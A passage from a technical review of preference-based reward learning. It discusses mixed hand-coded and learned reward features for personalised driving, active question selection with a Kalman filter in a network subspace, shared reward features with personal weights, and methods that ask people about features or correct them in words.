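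The mixed model predicted the test answers better than the hand-coded features alone for 14 of the 15 people, with improvements of 2% to 21%. Katz and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases, but the calculations below treat them as points. Predictions tended to improve little for people whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted well. User 3, the only person for whom the learned feature brought no improvement, had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features.

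To see what behaviour each reward would produce, Katz and colleagues picked the trajectory out of 10,000 that scored highest on it. With the hand-coded features, the chosen trajectories were almost identical for everyone except user 13, whose car began by reversing. User 13 had chosen many backward trajectories during the questions. With the mixed model, the trajectories varied from person to person, and all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided the red car.

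User 3's result is the most worrying in the study. The hand-coded reward predicted this user's choices more accurately than any other user's and produced a safe path, but adding a learned feature made the path unsafe. An obvious precaution is to keep the learned feature only if it improves accuracy on the validation answers. Katz and colleagues describe no such rule, and it would be a weak safeguard because an accuracy of 80% measured on the 30 validation answers has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

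### What the networks learned

A feature with four inputs is hard to plot, so Katz and colleagues fixed some inputs and varied the others. For user 1, they put the blue car in the middle lane, at 80% of its top speed and half a unit from the red car, and varied its heading through a full circle. The learned feature peaked when the car faced straight along the road and fell quickly to its minimum as the car turned to either side.

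The hand-coded heading feature, by contrast, is a sine curve, so a car pointing 30 degrees away from the direction of the road still gets 0.87 out of a possible 1, although it would soon leave its lane. The sine also scores driving backwards much lower than facing sideways, while user 1's learned feature scores them about the same. The learned feature is sensible near its peak, where a small error in heading matters. The rest of its curve probably depends on much less data, because trajectories optimised for reasonable weights seldom spend long facing sideways.

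Katz and colleagues then pointed the blue car straight ahead at top speed and varied its position relative to the red car. User 1's feature was low both close to the red car and off the road, so it captured a kind of collision avoidance and lane keeping as well as a preference about heading. It was highest just to the left of the red car, which Katz and colleagues interpret as a wish to maintain speed and keep up with traffic.

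The pattern was the same in front of the red car as behind it. This was inevitable, because the network received only the distance between the cars and so had the same blind spot as the hand-coded collision feature. Katz and colleagues therefore trained another network with a fifth input, the gap between the cars along the road divided by the difference in their speeds:

(y_blue − y_red) / (v_blue − v_red)

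With the extra input, user 1's feature lost its symmetry and became higher in front of the red car than behind it. The effect varied between users.

The fifth input is an odd way to provide this information. It is positive when the gap is growing and negative when it is shrinking, and its size is the time since the cars were level or the time until they will be. A blue car that is 10 metres ahead and 2 metres per second faster gets a value of 5, but so does one that is 10 metres behind and 2 metres per second slower. The network can tell these cases apart only by also using another input, the blue car's speed. The value also becomes enormous when the speeds are nearly equal. The gap itself, y_blue − y_red, would have been simpler, and the awkward formula might be one reason the results varied between people. The designer of a learned feature still has to decide what to measure, but does so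 by choosing the inputs instead of writing the feature's formula.

The learned feature differed from person to person. Most had higher values for driving straight ahead and negative values for driving backwards, but a few had higher values for turning right. For those few, according to Katz and colleagues, the weight on the hand-coded heading feature was high enough to cancel the effect.

This cancelling makes the mixed model harder to read than it looks. Suppose one model has a heading weight of 1 and a learned feature g with a weight of 1. Another has a heading weight of 1.5, and its learned feature is g − 0.5 × heading, also with a weight of 1. The two rewards are identical:

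1 × heading + g = 1.5 × heading + (g − 0.5 × heading)

In the second model, the heading weight is 50% larger and the learned feature seems to penalise driving straight, but the person's preferences are the same, so the two models can't be distinguished using comparisons. If a network can reproduce part of a hand-coded feature, neither that feature's weight nor the learned feature means much on its own. Plotting the total reward against heading would avoid this problem because the total is the same in both models.

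### How strong the accuracy result is

The network has 601 parameters: 4 × 100 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 100 weights from the hidden units to the output, and 101 constants. Seventy yes-or-no answers contain at most 70 bits of information. A network of this size could match 70 answers by memorising them, and then it would do no better than the hand-coded features on new questions. The test results are evidence that this did not happen for most of these drivers. The choice of networks does not explain the improvement either, because it depended only on the validation answers. The example in sisl's README takes the starting weights from the end of the querying phase, so those weights appear to reflect all 100 answers, including the ones for validation. That would make the validation results slightly better than they should be, but it would not affect the test.

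Overfitting does happen in similar settings. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a network learned each person's reward from raw data and a small set of that person's preferences. It did reasonably well on visual and auditory robot signals, with accuracies of 0.94 and 0.90, but overfitted on movements and failed to learn a reward that generalised. Katz and colleagues' network probably benefited from having only four inputs, which the designers had chosen for their relevance, and from starting with a reward that already worked.

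For a single person, the test is imprecise. If a model's accuracy is 80% on 75 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 75), or 4.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. A 2-point improvement is one or two more correct answers.

Both models answered the same questions, however, so it is fairer to compare them only on the questions where they disagreed. Suppose they disagreed on 14 questions, with the mixed model right on 10 and the hand-coded model right on 4. The mixed model's accuracy would be 8 points higher, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. If the split were 20 to 4, the gain would be 21 points and the probability about 0.2%. The largest improvements are therefore unlikely to be luck, but many of the small ones could be. Katz and colleagues do not report how often the two models disagreed,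 so readers cannot do this calculation for the actual participants from the paper.

The evidence is much stronger for the group. If the learned feature were equally likely to improve or worsen the predictions for each person, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as 14 out of 15, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵, or about 0.001. This sign test ignores the size of each improvement, but it supports the claim that the mixed model predicts people's choices better on questions like these 75. Each test trajectory was optimal for some set of weights on the hand-coded features, so the result may not extend to other kinds of driving.

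The study doesn't show why the predictions improved. Since the network's inputs overlap so much with the quantities behind the hand-coded features, the improvement may come mostly from fitting more flexible functions of those quantities. A reward that adds the squares and pairwise products of the four hand-coded features at each moment would have 14 weights instead of about 600 parameters, and might have improved the predictions as much. A Gaussian process over the features was another option, but Katz and colleagues didn't compare the mixed model with either alternative.

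They also do not report how accurate the hand-coded model would have been if gradient descent had adjusted its weights too. That adjustment could explain part of the gain, though probably not much, because the Bayesian estimate had already used the same answers. Without these tests, the study supports learning a more flexible reward, but it isn't clear that the flexibility had to come from a neural network.

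### Do the different trajectories reflect different people?

Katz and colleagues take the variety of optimal trajectories as evidence that the mixed model is more expressive. A more expressive model should produce more variety, but noise would too. Networks trained from different random starting points on the same person's answers can differ, especially in situations about which the answers give little information. Each person also trained their network on different questions. Fifteen networks trained on answers from 15 copies of one driver might therefore also have produced varied trajectories.

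Katz and colleagues kept five networks per person, so they could have compared the trajectories from one person's networks with those from different people's networks. If the trajectories varied about as much within a person as between people, the variety would reveal little about personal preferences. The shared test questions allow another check. If user 1's reward predicts user 1's answers much better than user 2's reward does, and the reverse holds for user 2, the two rewards have captured a real difference.

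Even if people's preferences really differ, they may not like the trajectories that result. The optimised trajectories differed and nearly all were safe, but nobody asked the participants to watch their own and compare it with the one from the hand-coded features, or with another participant's. Katz and colleagues fairly describe their support for more personal driving as qualitative.

User 3's result shows why it is important to watch the trajectories. The training questions contained only trajectories that the hand-coded features considered good for some weights. The learned feature therefore had little to constrain it on other trajectories, and a search through 10,000 trajectories can find one where its value is too high. This may explain user 3's result, although Katz and colleagues did not identify the cause.

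### Choosing questions while the network learns

The hand-coded features also determined which questions people answered. The querying rule selected questions to distinguish between plausible weights on those four features. It was not designed to test, for example, whether a driver would rather be ahead of the red car or behind it, because no hand-coded feature distinguished the two. Any information in the answers about what the features lacked was therefore accidental. Katz and colleagues recognised this and proposed alternating between asking questions and training the network.

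The form of a reward model limits how much it can learn from well-chosen questions. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model trained on actively selected questions stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, but a Gaussian process with the same querying method kept improving. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) targets features that a person's earlier demonstrations left unclear, but it still assumes that the reward is linear in a given list of features, so the limit remains.

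Calculating information gain for a neural network with a Markov chain is slow because the algorithm has to sample thousands of parameters instead of four weights. Many researchers instead train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, although an ensemble of five networks provides only five samples. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces the computation for language models by keeping the language model fixed and training an ensemble of small networks on the features it computes.

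Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a distribution over the parameters of a single network and update it after every answer. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 parameters. A normal distribution over 5,000 parameters would need a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik let the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. They rely on earlier findings that networks have far more parameters than they need, so good solutions exist within a much smaller space.

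They first find the 200 directions. Starting with eight answered comparisons, they train the network for 420 steps of gradient descent, discard the first 20 steps and save the parameters at every other step after that. This gives 200 snapshots of the network as it learns. A singular value decomposition turns the snapshots into 200 perpendicular directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. Since 200 snapshots can span at most 200 directions, this step discards nothing. Every network that the method considers then has parameters

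θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the final snapshot and z is a list of 200 numbers. The prior for z is a normal distribution centred on zero.

The main loop resembles the one for linear rewards. The algorithm draws 100 values of z, converts each to a full network, and calculates the information gain of candidate pairs from a pool of 150,000. It shows the person the pair with the highest gain, then updates the distribution over z with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers developed this method to track quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z and the measurement is the person's answer.

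Suppose the current distribution has mean m and covariance matrix S, and P is the probability of choosing A at the mean. The filter approximates P as a linear function of z, with slope

H = P(1 − P) × (gradient of R(A) − gradient of R(B))

With y equal to 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, the update is

K = SHᵀ / (HSHᵀ + V)

new m = m + K × (y − P)

new S = S − KHS

V is the assumed noise in the answer, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07, the same as the starting variance in each direction. K determines how far the surprise in the answer moves the mean. Before each update, the filter adds a very small amount to the variances so it never stops learning entirely.

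This example uses one direction and invented numbers. The mean m starts at 0 and the variance at 0.07, and each unit of z adds 4 to the reward of A minus the reward of B. At the mean, this difference is −0.2, so P is 0.45. The slope H is 0.45 × 0.55 × 4, or 0.99, and K is 0.50. If the person chooses A, the surprise is 0.55 and m rises by about 0.27. The difference in reward then becomes 0.9, P rises to 0.71, and the variance falls by half, to 0.035.

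The filter is fast because it uses each answer only once. In logistic regression, the most surprising answers change the model most. Here, because V is constant, updates shrink along with the slope H when the model is confident, even if it is wrong. If the difference in the example had been −4 instead of −0.2, the model would have given A a probability of only 0.02, and a choice of A would have raised the difference by about 0.3 rather than 1.1. This protects the network against careless answers, but it also makes confident early mistakes hard to undo. Zhou and Biyik's full method repeats the linear approximation five times for each answer, which should reduce the effect somewhat.

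### What the filter gains

Zhou and Biyik tested their method on 12 simulated tasks, including running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A program answered the questions according to a known reward and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Each method received 60 answers after the initial eight, about as many as Katz and colleagues' drivers provided for training. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how much probability its learned reward gave to the correct answers on 3,000 test questions, averaged over the course of learning.

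The alternatives were an ensemble of five networks, a single network with random units switched off (dropout), a Laplace approximation for the whole network, and a Markov chain for the last layer only. The table shows how much each method improved when questions were chosen by information gain rather than at random, and how far the filter was ahead of each alternative when both used information gain.

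| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value | Filter's lead over this method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter in 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Markov chain for the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.064 |

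The filter clearly beat three of the four alternatives and roughly tied with the Markov chain. But choosing its questions barely improved on asking random ones, and Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that the difference was not statistically significant. On average, the filter with random questions would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. Most of the filter's advantage therefore came from how it learns from answers rather than how it picks questions. Two other rules for choosing questions, one based on disagreement between samples and the other on uncertainty about the answer, did no better than random questions when used with the filter.

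The filter's speed is a clearer advantage. A full run with chosen questions took about 12 minutes with the filter. The ensemble took about five times as long, and the Markov chain took nearly 13 hours. The comparison favours the filter, because the other methods retrained on all the earlier answers each time. When Zhou and Biyik limited these methods to a similar amount of computing, those that depend on gradient descent failed to learn. The Markov chain still learned well but remained slower.

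The method seems fairly robust to how the 200 directions are chosen. Random directions did about as well as those from the snapshots once there were enough of them, and they made it possible to start with no answered comparisons. The method is more sensitive to the assumed noise levels. If the starting variance is too high and V too low, the network overfits after a few questions. If the variance is too low and V too high, it hardly learns. These settings are hard to tune on only 60 answers from one person.

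Zhou and Biyik also trained on comparisons from a crowd of human annotators. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators disagreed with each other, which a single reward can't represent, and say that the method is meant for one person at a time. Disagreement may well be the reason, but they did not test the method on one real person's answers, the situation Katz and colleagues studied.

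Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed similarly across all the methods, either matching robots trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

Zhou and Biyik used no hand-coded features, but their filter could also fit a model that combines them with a learned feature. For Katz and colleagues' reward, it would track the four weights and the 200 network coordinates as one list of 204 numbers. The covariance matrix would show when changes in a hand-coded weight and the learned feature could offset each other without changing any prediction. The method could also choose a comparison to test whether a driver prefers to be ahead or behind as soon as the plausible networks gave different predictions about it, provided that the inputs distinguished the two.

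Choosing from a fixed pool gives up one advantage of Katz and colleagues' approach, since the pool may not contain the trajectory a robot would follow under the current reward. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) includes a method that creates new pairs during learning by running the controller learned so far. In numerical tests, it outperformed random questions and came closer to the results of a larger set of answers. With a mixed model, questions like these would show the person the learned feature's mistakes while there was still time to correct them. If user 3 had seen the unsafe path beside the safe one from the hand-coded features, the answer would have given the network direct evidence against the unsafe path.

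## Getting features from other people and from direct questions

Katz and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 15 drivers, using only that driver's 70 training answers. If drivers care about many of the same things, a researcher could learn the features from all 1,050 answers and use each person's own answers only to find that person's weights. A researcher could also get more information from each person by asking about the features directly, such as which one decided a choice or what the robot has overlooked.

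### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, combine learned features with a linear reward. For person h, the reward of an option x is

r_h(x) = w_h · φ(x)

A single neural network computes the list of features φ(x) for everyone, and each person has their own list of weights w_h. Barreto and colleagues developed this model for text, where x is a prompt and its response, but x could also be a trajectory.

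For each comparison in training, the model predicts the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the weights of the person who answered. Gradient descent then updates those weights and the shared network together. This requires no extra information except an anonymous label showing which answers came from the same person.

For a new person, the network stays fixed and the person's answers determine only the feature weights. Researchers fit these weights with the same logistic regression they use for hand-coded features.

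If Katz and colleagues' network computed eight features shared by all 15 drivers, instead of one feature for each driver, it would have 1,308 shared parameters and 120 personal weights. Fifteen separate networks have 9,015 parameters. A sixteenth driver would only need to answer enough questions to fit eight weights instead of a whole network.

The labels matter because people disagree. Suppose half of all drivers pick A over B 90% of the time and the other half pick A 20% of the time. A single reward function for all drivers does best by always predicting A, which is right 55% of the time. A model given each driver's group is right 85% of the time.

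The learned features don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, weights of 1 on speed and 2 on distance give the same reward as weights of 1 on "speed plus distance" and 1 on distance. As in the mixed model, comparisons can't distinguish these two sets of features, however many people answer. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use, but without some constraint the network could just as well learn mixtures of those criteria.

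### How many people, and how many answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also ask how well a model's loss on the training answers reflects its expected loss over the whole population. With m people, n answers from each and probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (V_within/n + V_between))]

where g = ln(2/δ) and the loss lies between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies from question to question for the same person, averaged over people. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person.

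Asking each person more questions reduces only the V_within term. The table gives the bound at 95% confidence for invented variances of 0.05 within people and 0.01 between them.

| People | Answers from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0.191 |
| 15 | Unlimited | 0.190 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.018 |

With 15 people, asking each more questions makes almost no difference, because 15 people may not be representative. Spreading the same 1,500 answers over 150 people cuts the bound by about four fifths. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is always lowest with one answer per person.

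That design would be a poor choice for a model with personal weights, since a single answer can't determine eight weights. The bound applies to a model chosen in advance and doesn't count the data needed to fit each person's weights. Barreto and colleagues treat this fitting as part of the model, which requires an additional small set of answers from each person. A researcher would want many people and at least a few dozen answers from each.

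A second bound, for a model chosen by fitting, grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models, but Barreto and colleagues' general estimate of that number is too large to give a useful sample size. The analysis does show that personal weights are a bad idea when everyone has the same preferences, because a model that distinguishes between people then can't predict any better and will generally need more data.

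### Tests with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with pairs of responses, using 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. They ignored the original preferences and simulated raters instead. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many words it repeated from the prompt. This gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible raters. They did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features, usually 32, from the raters' choices. The network was Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model.

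In the main comparison, 60 raters provided the training answers, and 500 others served as newcomers who answered 10 questions each.

| Method | Test accuracy for newcomers |
|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0.626 |
| Personal weights on features learned without rater labels | 0.629 |
| Personal weights and a small nonlinear network, trained together on the newcomers' answers | 0.554 |
| Shared features learned with rater labels | 0.705 |

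The method in the second row had 1,024 features to weight, but they came from a network trained to predict the average rater, and personal weights on them gave almost no improvement. To learn features that distinguish people, the network apparently needs training data that identifies which answers came from the same person.

Barreto and colleagues also gave the 10 answers to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next choice. Both did about as well as chance. Their predictions seem to have been based on the models' own standards of quality, which have little to do with adverbs, rather than on the examples. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

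Accuracy for newcomers rose from 0.548 after one answer to 0.589 after five, 0.705 after ten, 0.766 after thirty and 0.790 after ninety. After five answers, personal weights were still less accurate than a single reward for everyone, which scored 0.626. A newcomer would therefore be better off starting with the group's average weights and moving away from them gradually, as with a Bayesian prior centred on that average.

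Newcomers need to give only a small number of answers because the shared features were learned from a very large number of answers by other raters. Training used 6,000 batches of 32 comparisons, or about 3,200 answers from each of the 60 raters. These raters were simulated and never made mistakes.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, replacing the simulated raters with existing reward models that had each learned from many real people's preferences. They used eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, and left out one at a time to treat as a newcomer with 50 answers. In most cases, shared features matched or clearly beat the alternatives. But the test included only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, which makes personal weights look more useful than they would be on ordinary pairs.

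### What carries over to trajectories

Neither the model nor the bound depends on text. For driving, the network could compute features at every moment and sum them over the trajectory. Barreto and colleagues point out that a designer can also add hand-coded features to the learned list, which would give a mixed model in which everyone shares the learned features.

They tested the model only on text, however, and robotics is a harder setting. Gemma had already learned a great deal about language before it was trained on preferences, while Katz and colleagues' networks started from random values. Their drivers gave 1,500 answers in total, including those for validation, compared with about 192,000 in the text experiment. Real drivers also answer inconsistently, and in that study each driver answered different training questions, so what the network learned as differences between people could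 have come from differences between their questions.

Barreto and colleagues mention two other groups that proposed nearly the same model at about the same time. One group also actively chose which questions to ask the newcomer and ran a small experiment with people. Choosing questions actively should be just as easy with trajectories, because only the weights remain to be learned.

Pooling comparisons from many people can reveal a feature that nobody has listed or could describe, if it affects enough people's choices and the network's inputs contain the necessary information. The shared features may not represent a preference that only one driver in the group has, and adjusting that driver's weights can't add the missing feature.

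### Asking which feature decided the choice

A person who has just chosen between two trajectories often knows why. Basu and colleagues therefore follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They model the answer as

P(feature f) = exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|) / (sum of the same expression over all features)

so people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A larger β means that they identify it more reliably. As written, the formula works only for positive weights, because a strongly negative weight makes its feature look unimportant.

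In this report's first example, trajectory A was 1.4 worse on speed and 1.2 better on collisions, and the person's weights were 1 for speed and 2 for collisions. Speed therefore contributes 1.4 to the comparison and collisions contribute 2.4. With β = 1, the person names collisions with a probability of 0.73.

This answer adds little here, because the choice of A had already implied that 1.2 times the collision weight is greater than 1.4 times the speed weight. The question is more useful when one trajectory is better on both features. If A is better by 0.5 on speed and 0.6 on collisions, everyone with positive weights should choose A, so the choice reveals almost nothing. But someone who names speed as the reason must, if they answer without error, weight it at least 1.2 times as heavily as collisions.

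The number of features also affects how much information an answer can provide. Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, so a choice and a reason together have 14 possible answers and can provide up to 3.8 bits, compared with up to one bit for a choice alone.

The first experiments simulated people who never made mistakes, with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. Adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and reduced regret. Answers from a pilot with a few real people were then used to make the simulations more realistic. Their estimated rationality coefficient, which measures how consistently they answered the comparisons, was 5.65 when the feature question followed and 1.6 for comparisons alone. When two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, this means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%.

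Most of the participants thought that explaining a choice makes people choose more carefully, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two methods also selected different pairs. The method with feature questions tended to select trajectories that differed in very few features, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that these may be easier to compare. Asking for reasons on half of a fixed set of pairs would separate the two explanations.

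In the main study, ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 questions of each type. They then compared the trajectories that each learned reward produced in ten new situations. They chose the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time and rated it higher on all four scales, including whether they would want to ride in the car. This is stronger evidence than test accuracy because people judged the resulting behaviour. But participants had to give a reason as well as a choice for each feature question, and the study did not give the comparison-only method extra questions or time to compensate.

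Letting people skip the feature question also helped. For one simulated person, the probability the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8 when the person could say "I don't know". It fell to 0.23 when the algorithm also tried to predict which questions the person would skip. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their rule for choosing questions, works badly with this kind of prediction.

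In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare examples and also to say which features of an example they like. A driver might choose trajectory A but add that its distance from the red car was good and its speed was not, which gives the direction of both weights. The name comes from pragmatics, the study of how listeners infer more than a speaker says. If someone explains a choice by mentioning two features out of seven, a listener assumes that the other five mattered less. The researchers' method can be used whether or not people say which features matter to them. In image and text tasks, it learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than choices alone required. The researchers also ran an experiment in which people foraged for mushrooms.

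Both methods need features that people understand, since nobody could say whether output 17 of a neural network decided their choice. Both also encourage false explanations when the list of features is incomplete. A driver who rejected a trajectory for its jerky steering, but can only pick from lane, speed, heading and collisions, may pick whichever seems closest. Offering "something else" as an answer would be a simple precaution. If people often chose it, the designer would know that a feature was missing and which clips to watch to find it.

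### Asking about features that earlier teaching missed

Demonstrations often teach some features well and others badly. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Merker and colleagues start with such demonstrations, then use comparisons to learn the features that the demonstrations taught badly.

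Their method sorts the listed features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones. Well-taught features are those that the demonstrations consistently optimised, and underspecified features are relevant ones that the demonstrations did not consistently optimise. A language model votes ten times on each feature to identify the irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The method then builds a normal distribution over the weights as the prior for the comparisons. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, treats all weights for underspecified features as equally plausible within the usual length limit, and holds the weights of irrelevant features close to zero.

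The prior matters because careless demonstrations can make a learner confidently wrong. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0 for distance from people, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the person's true weight is 0.6. The true weight is six standard deviations from the estimate, so the learner needs the first few answers just to correct the mistake. With a flat prior for that weight, the learner starts out uncertain, and choosing questions by information gain automatically favours questions about that weight.

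The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Xing showed that uneven attention can distort a reward, but here the robot directs the person's attention to one feature and assumes that the answer depends only on that feature.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying coffee or a kitchen utensil. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. The new prior improved on standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and underspecified features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions.

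When one feature was underspecified, directing the simulated person's attention to it helped at first, but performance then declined. An answer based only on distance from people doesn't show how that distance trades off against other features. As these answers accumulate, the estimated weight for distance grows, and because the weight vector has a maximum length of one, the other weights must shrink. If the weight for distance reaches 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.44, however accurately it was learned from demonstrations. The robot should therefore ask people to focus on one feature for only a short time, then return to ordinary comparisons.

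In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the requests to focus each led to better rewards after ten questions (both p < 0.001), and using both worked best. The requests to focus also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants did not significantly prefer these requests, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

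The study's conditions favoured the method. Merker and colleagues simulated the flawed demonstrations, gave the method the correct three groups and told participants what the robot should take into account. The study therefore shows that the questions work when the diagnosis is right. In the simulations, where the method had to make its own diagnosis, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, so it started with a worse reward.

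Merker and colleagues also compared their participants' ratings with those of an earlier group who had physically guided a robot arm to correct it. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

### Demonstrating a missing feature

None of these questions can reveal a feature that isn't on the list. Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the method by Bobu and colleagues, uses a low rationality coefficient to detect that a feature is missing, then asks the person to teach it. The person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they would start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move the hand away.

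A neural network learns the feature from these movements, using the robot's raw state as input, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects. Bobu and colleagues train it on pairs of states from the same movement, with a formula like Bradley–Terry, to give the earlier state a higher value. A movement with 20 recorded states provides 190 pairs, but they overlap so much that they contain far less information than 190 separate answers. The robot then adds the feature to its list and updates the weights.

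Bobu and colleagues compared this with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. Teaching the feature separately needed less data and produced a reward that generalised better, in experiments with a physical robot arm and in a user study in simulation. This makes sense because a demonstration of the whole task mixes the effects of every feature, while the guided movement isolates one.

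The person has to know what the missing feature is, though not its formula, and be able to vary it steadily in one direction. This is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for smooth steering, which a single state doesn't capture.

### Correcting the list of features in words

It may be easier to say what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses a language model to edit a robot's list of features. The person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model then makes up to three kinds of change:

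- add a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and write the code that computes it
- generalise a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices
- remove a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance to a bowl

The formulas stay fixed while the robot learns the weights, as with the features a language model writes in EARS. FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations, but it could use comparisons instead.

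The researchers first tested FLEX in a simple grid world, with seven scenarios that required different combinations of changes. They scored behaviour from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in every scenario. A method that could only add features dropped to 0.59 in some scenarios, and one that listed everything and then removed features fell as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list at once gave erratic results, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

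In separate tests of each step, adding a feature still went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and removing in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them. Some errors may have little effect, since fitting can give an unnecessary feature a small weight.

In another test, a simulated robot arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects changed between corrections. In one stage, a phone lay on top of the laptop. The robot avoided both, so its behaviour didn't reveal that it had a feature only for laptops. When the researchers removed the laptop, the robot had no reason to avoid the phone. After the next correction, FLEX generalised the feature to electronic devices. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they kept features that no longer mattered.

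Twelve people then typed corrections for three of the methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the remove-only method only on understanding their intentions. Participants saw the trajectory they were meant to teach, so the study did not test whether FLEX can discover what a person privately wants. When the researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward.

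The language model also had a lot of help in the experiments. The description of each scene listed properties of the objects, and "electronic" was already among those of the laptop and the phone, so FLEX was given the category it needed, though not as a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that common sense works well for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. That is a serious limitation if the purpose of a new feature is to capture how one person differs from everyone else. FLEX also uses corrections only to change the list of features and ignores what they imply about weights. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" shows that an existing feature deserves more weight.

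### Choosing between these methods

None of these studies compared all the methods with the same people and task, so we can't rank the methods from their results. The methods differ mainly in what they require.

| Method | What the person does | What the researcher needs beforehand | Can it find an unlisted feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features with personal weights | Compares trajectories | Many other people's answers, labelled by person | Yes, if it affects their choices and the inputs contain it |
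| Feature questions | Compares trajectories and names the deciding feature | A list of features that people understand | No |
| Pragmatic feature preferences | Compares examples and says which features are good | A list of features that people understand | No |
| Questions about underspecified features | Demonstrates the task, then compares trajectories | A list that includes the underspecified features | No |
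| Feature Expansive Reward Learning | Guides the robot from high to low values of the feature | Inputs that contain the feature | Yes, if the person can isolate it |
| FLEX | Types corrections and demonstrates the task | A description of the scene and a language model | Yes, if the person can describe it and code can compute it |

With the four hand-coded features, the driver who hates following closely but doesn't mind pulling in just ahead of the red car would answer a feature question with "collisions". That answer is true but doesn't distinguish between the two situations. Pooled answers could reveal the difference if enough other drivers also treat ahead and behind differently, and if the network's input includes more than the distance between the cars. The driver could also say "don't follow so closely", and a language model could write a feature for the gap behind the red car.

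Another driver may dislike a trajectory without knowing why. This driver can't name the feature, demonstrate it or type a useful correction, so pooling is the only one of these methods that could find it. But pooling would need answers from many other drivers, and no published driving study has collected anything close to the number that Barreto and colleagues used for text.

Once a driver has named a feature, comparisons are still a good way to find its weight. The driver's earlier answers remain useful, because a computer can calculate the new feature for every trajectory already compared. If the gap behind the red car varied enough among those trajectories, the learner could estimate the gap's weight without asking another question. Otherwise, the driver would need to compare a few new pairs of trajectories in which the gap differs.

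## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

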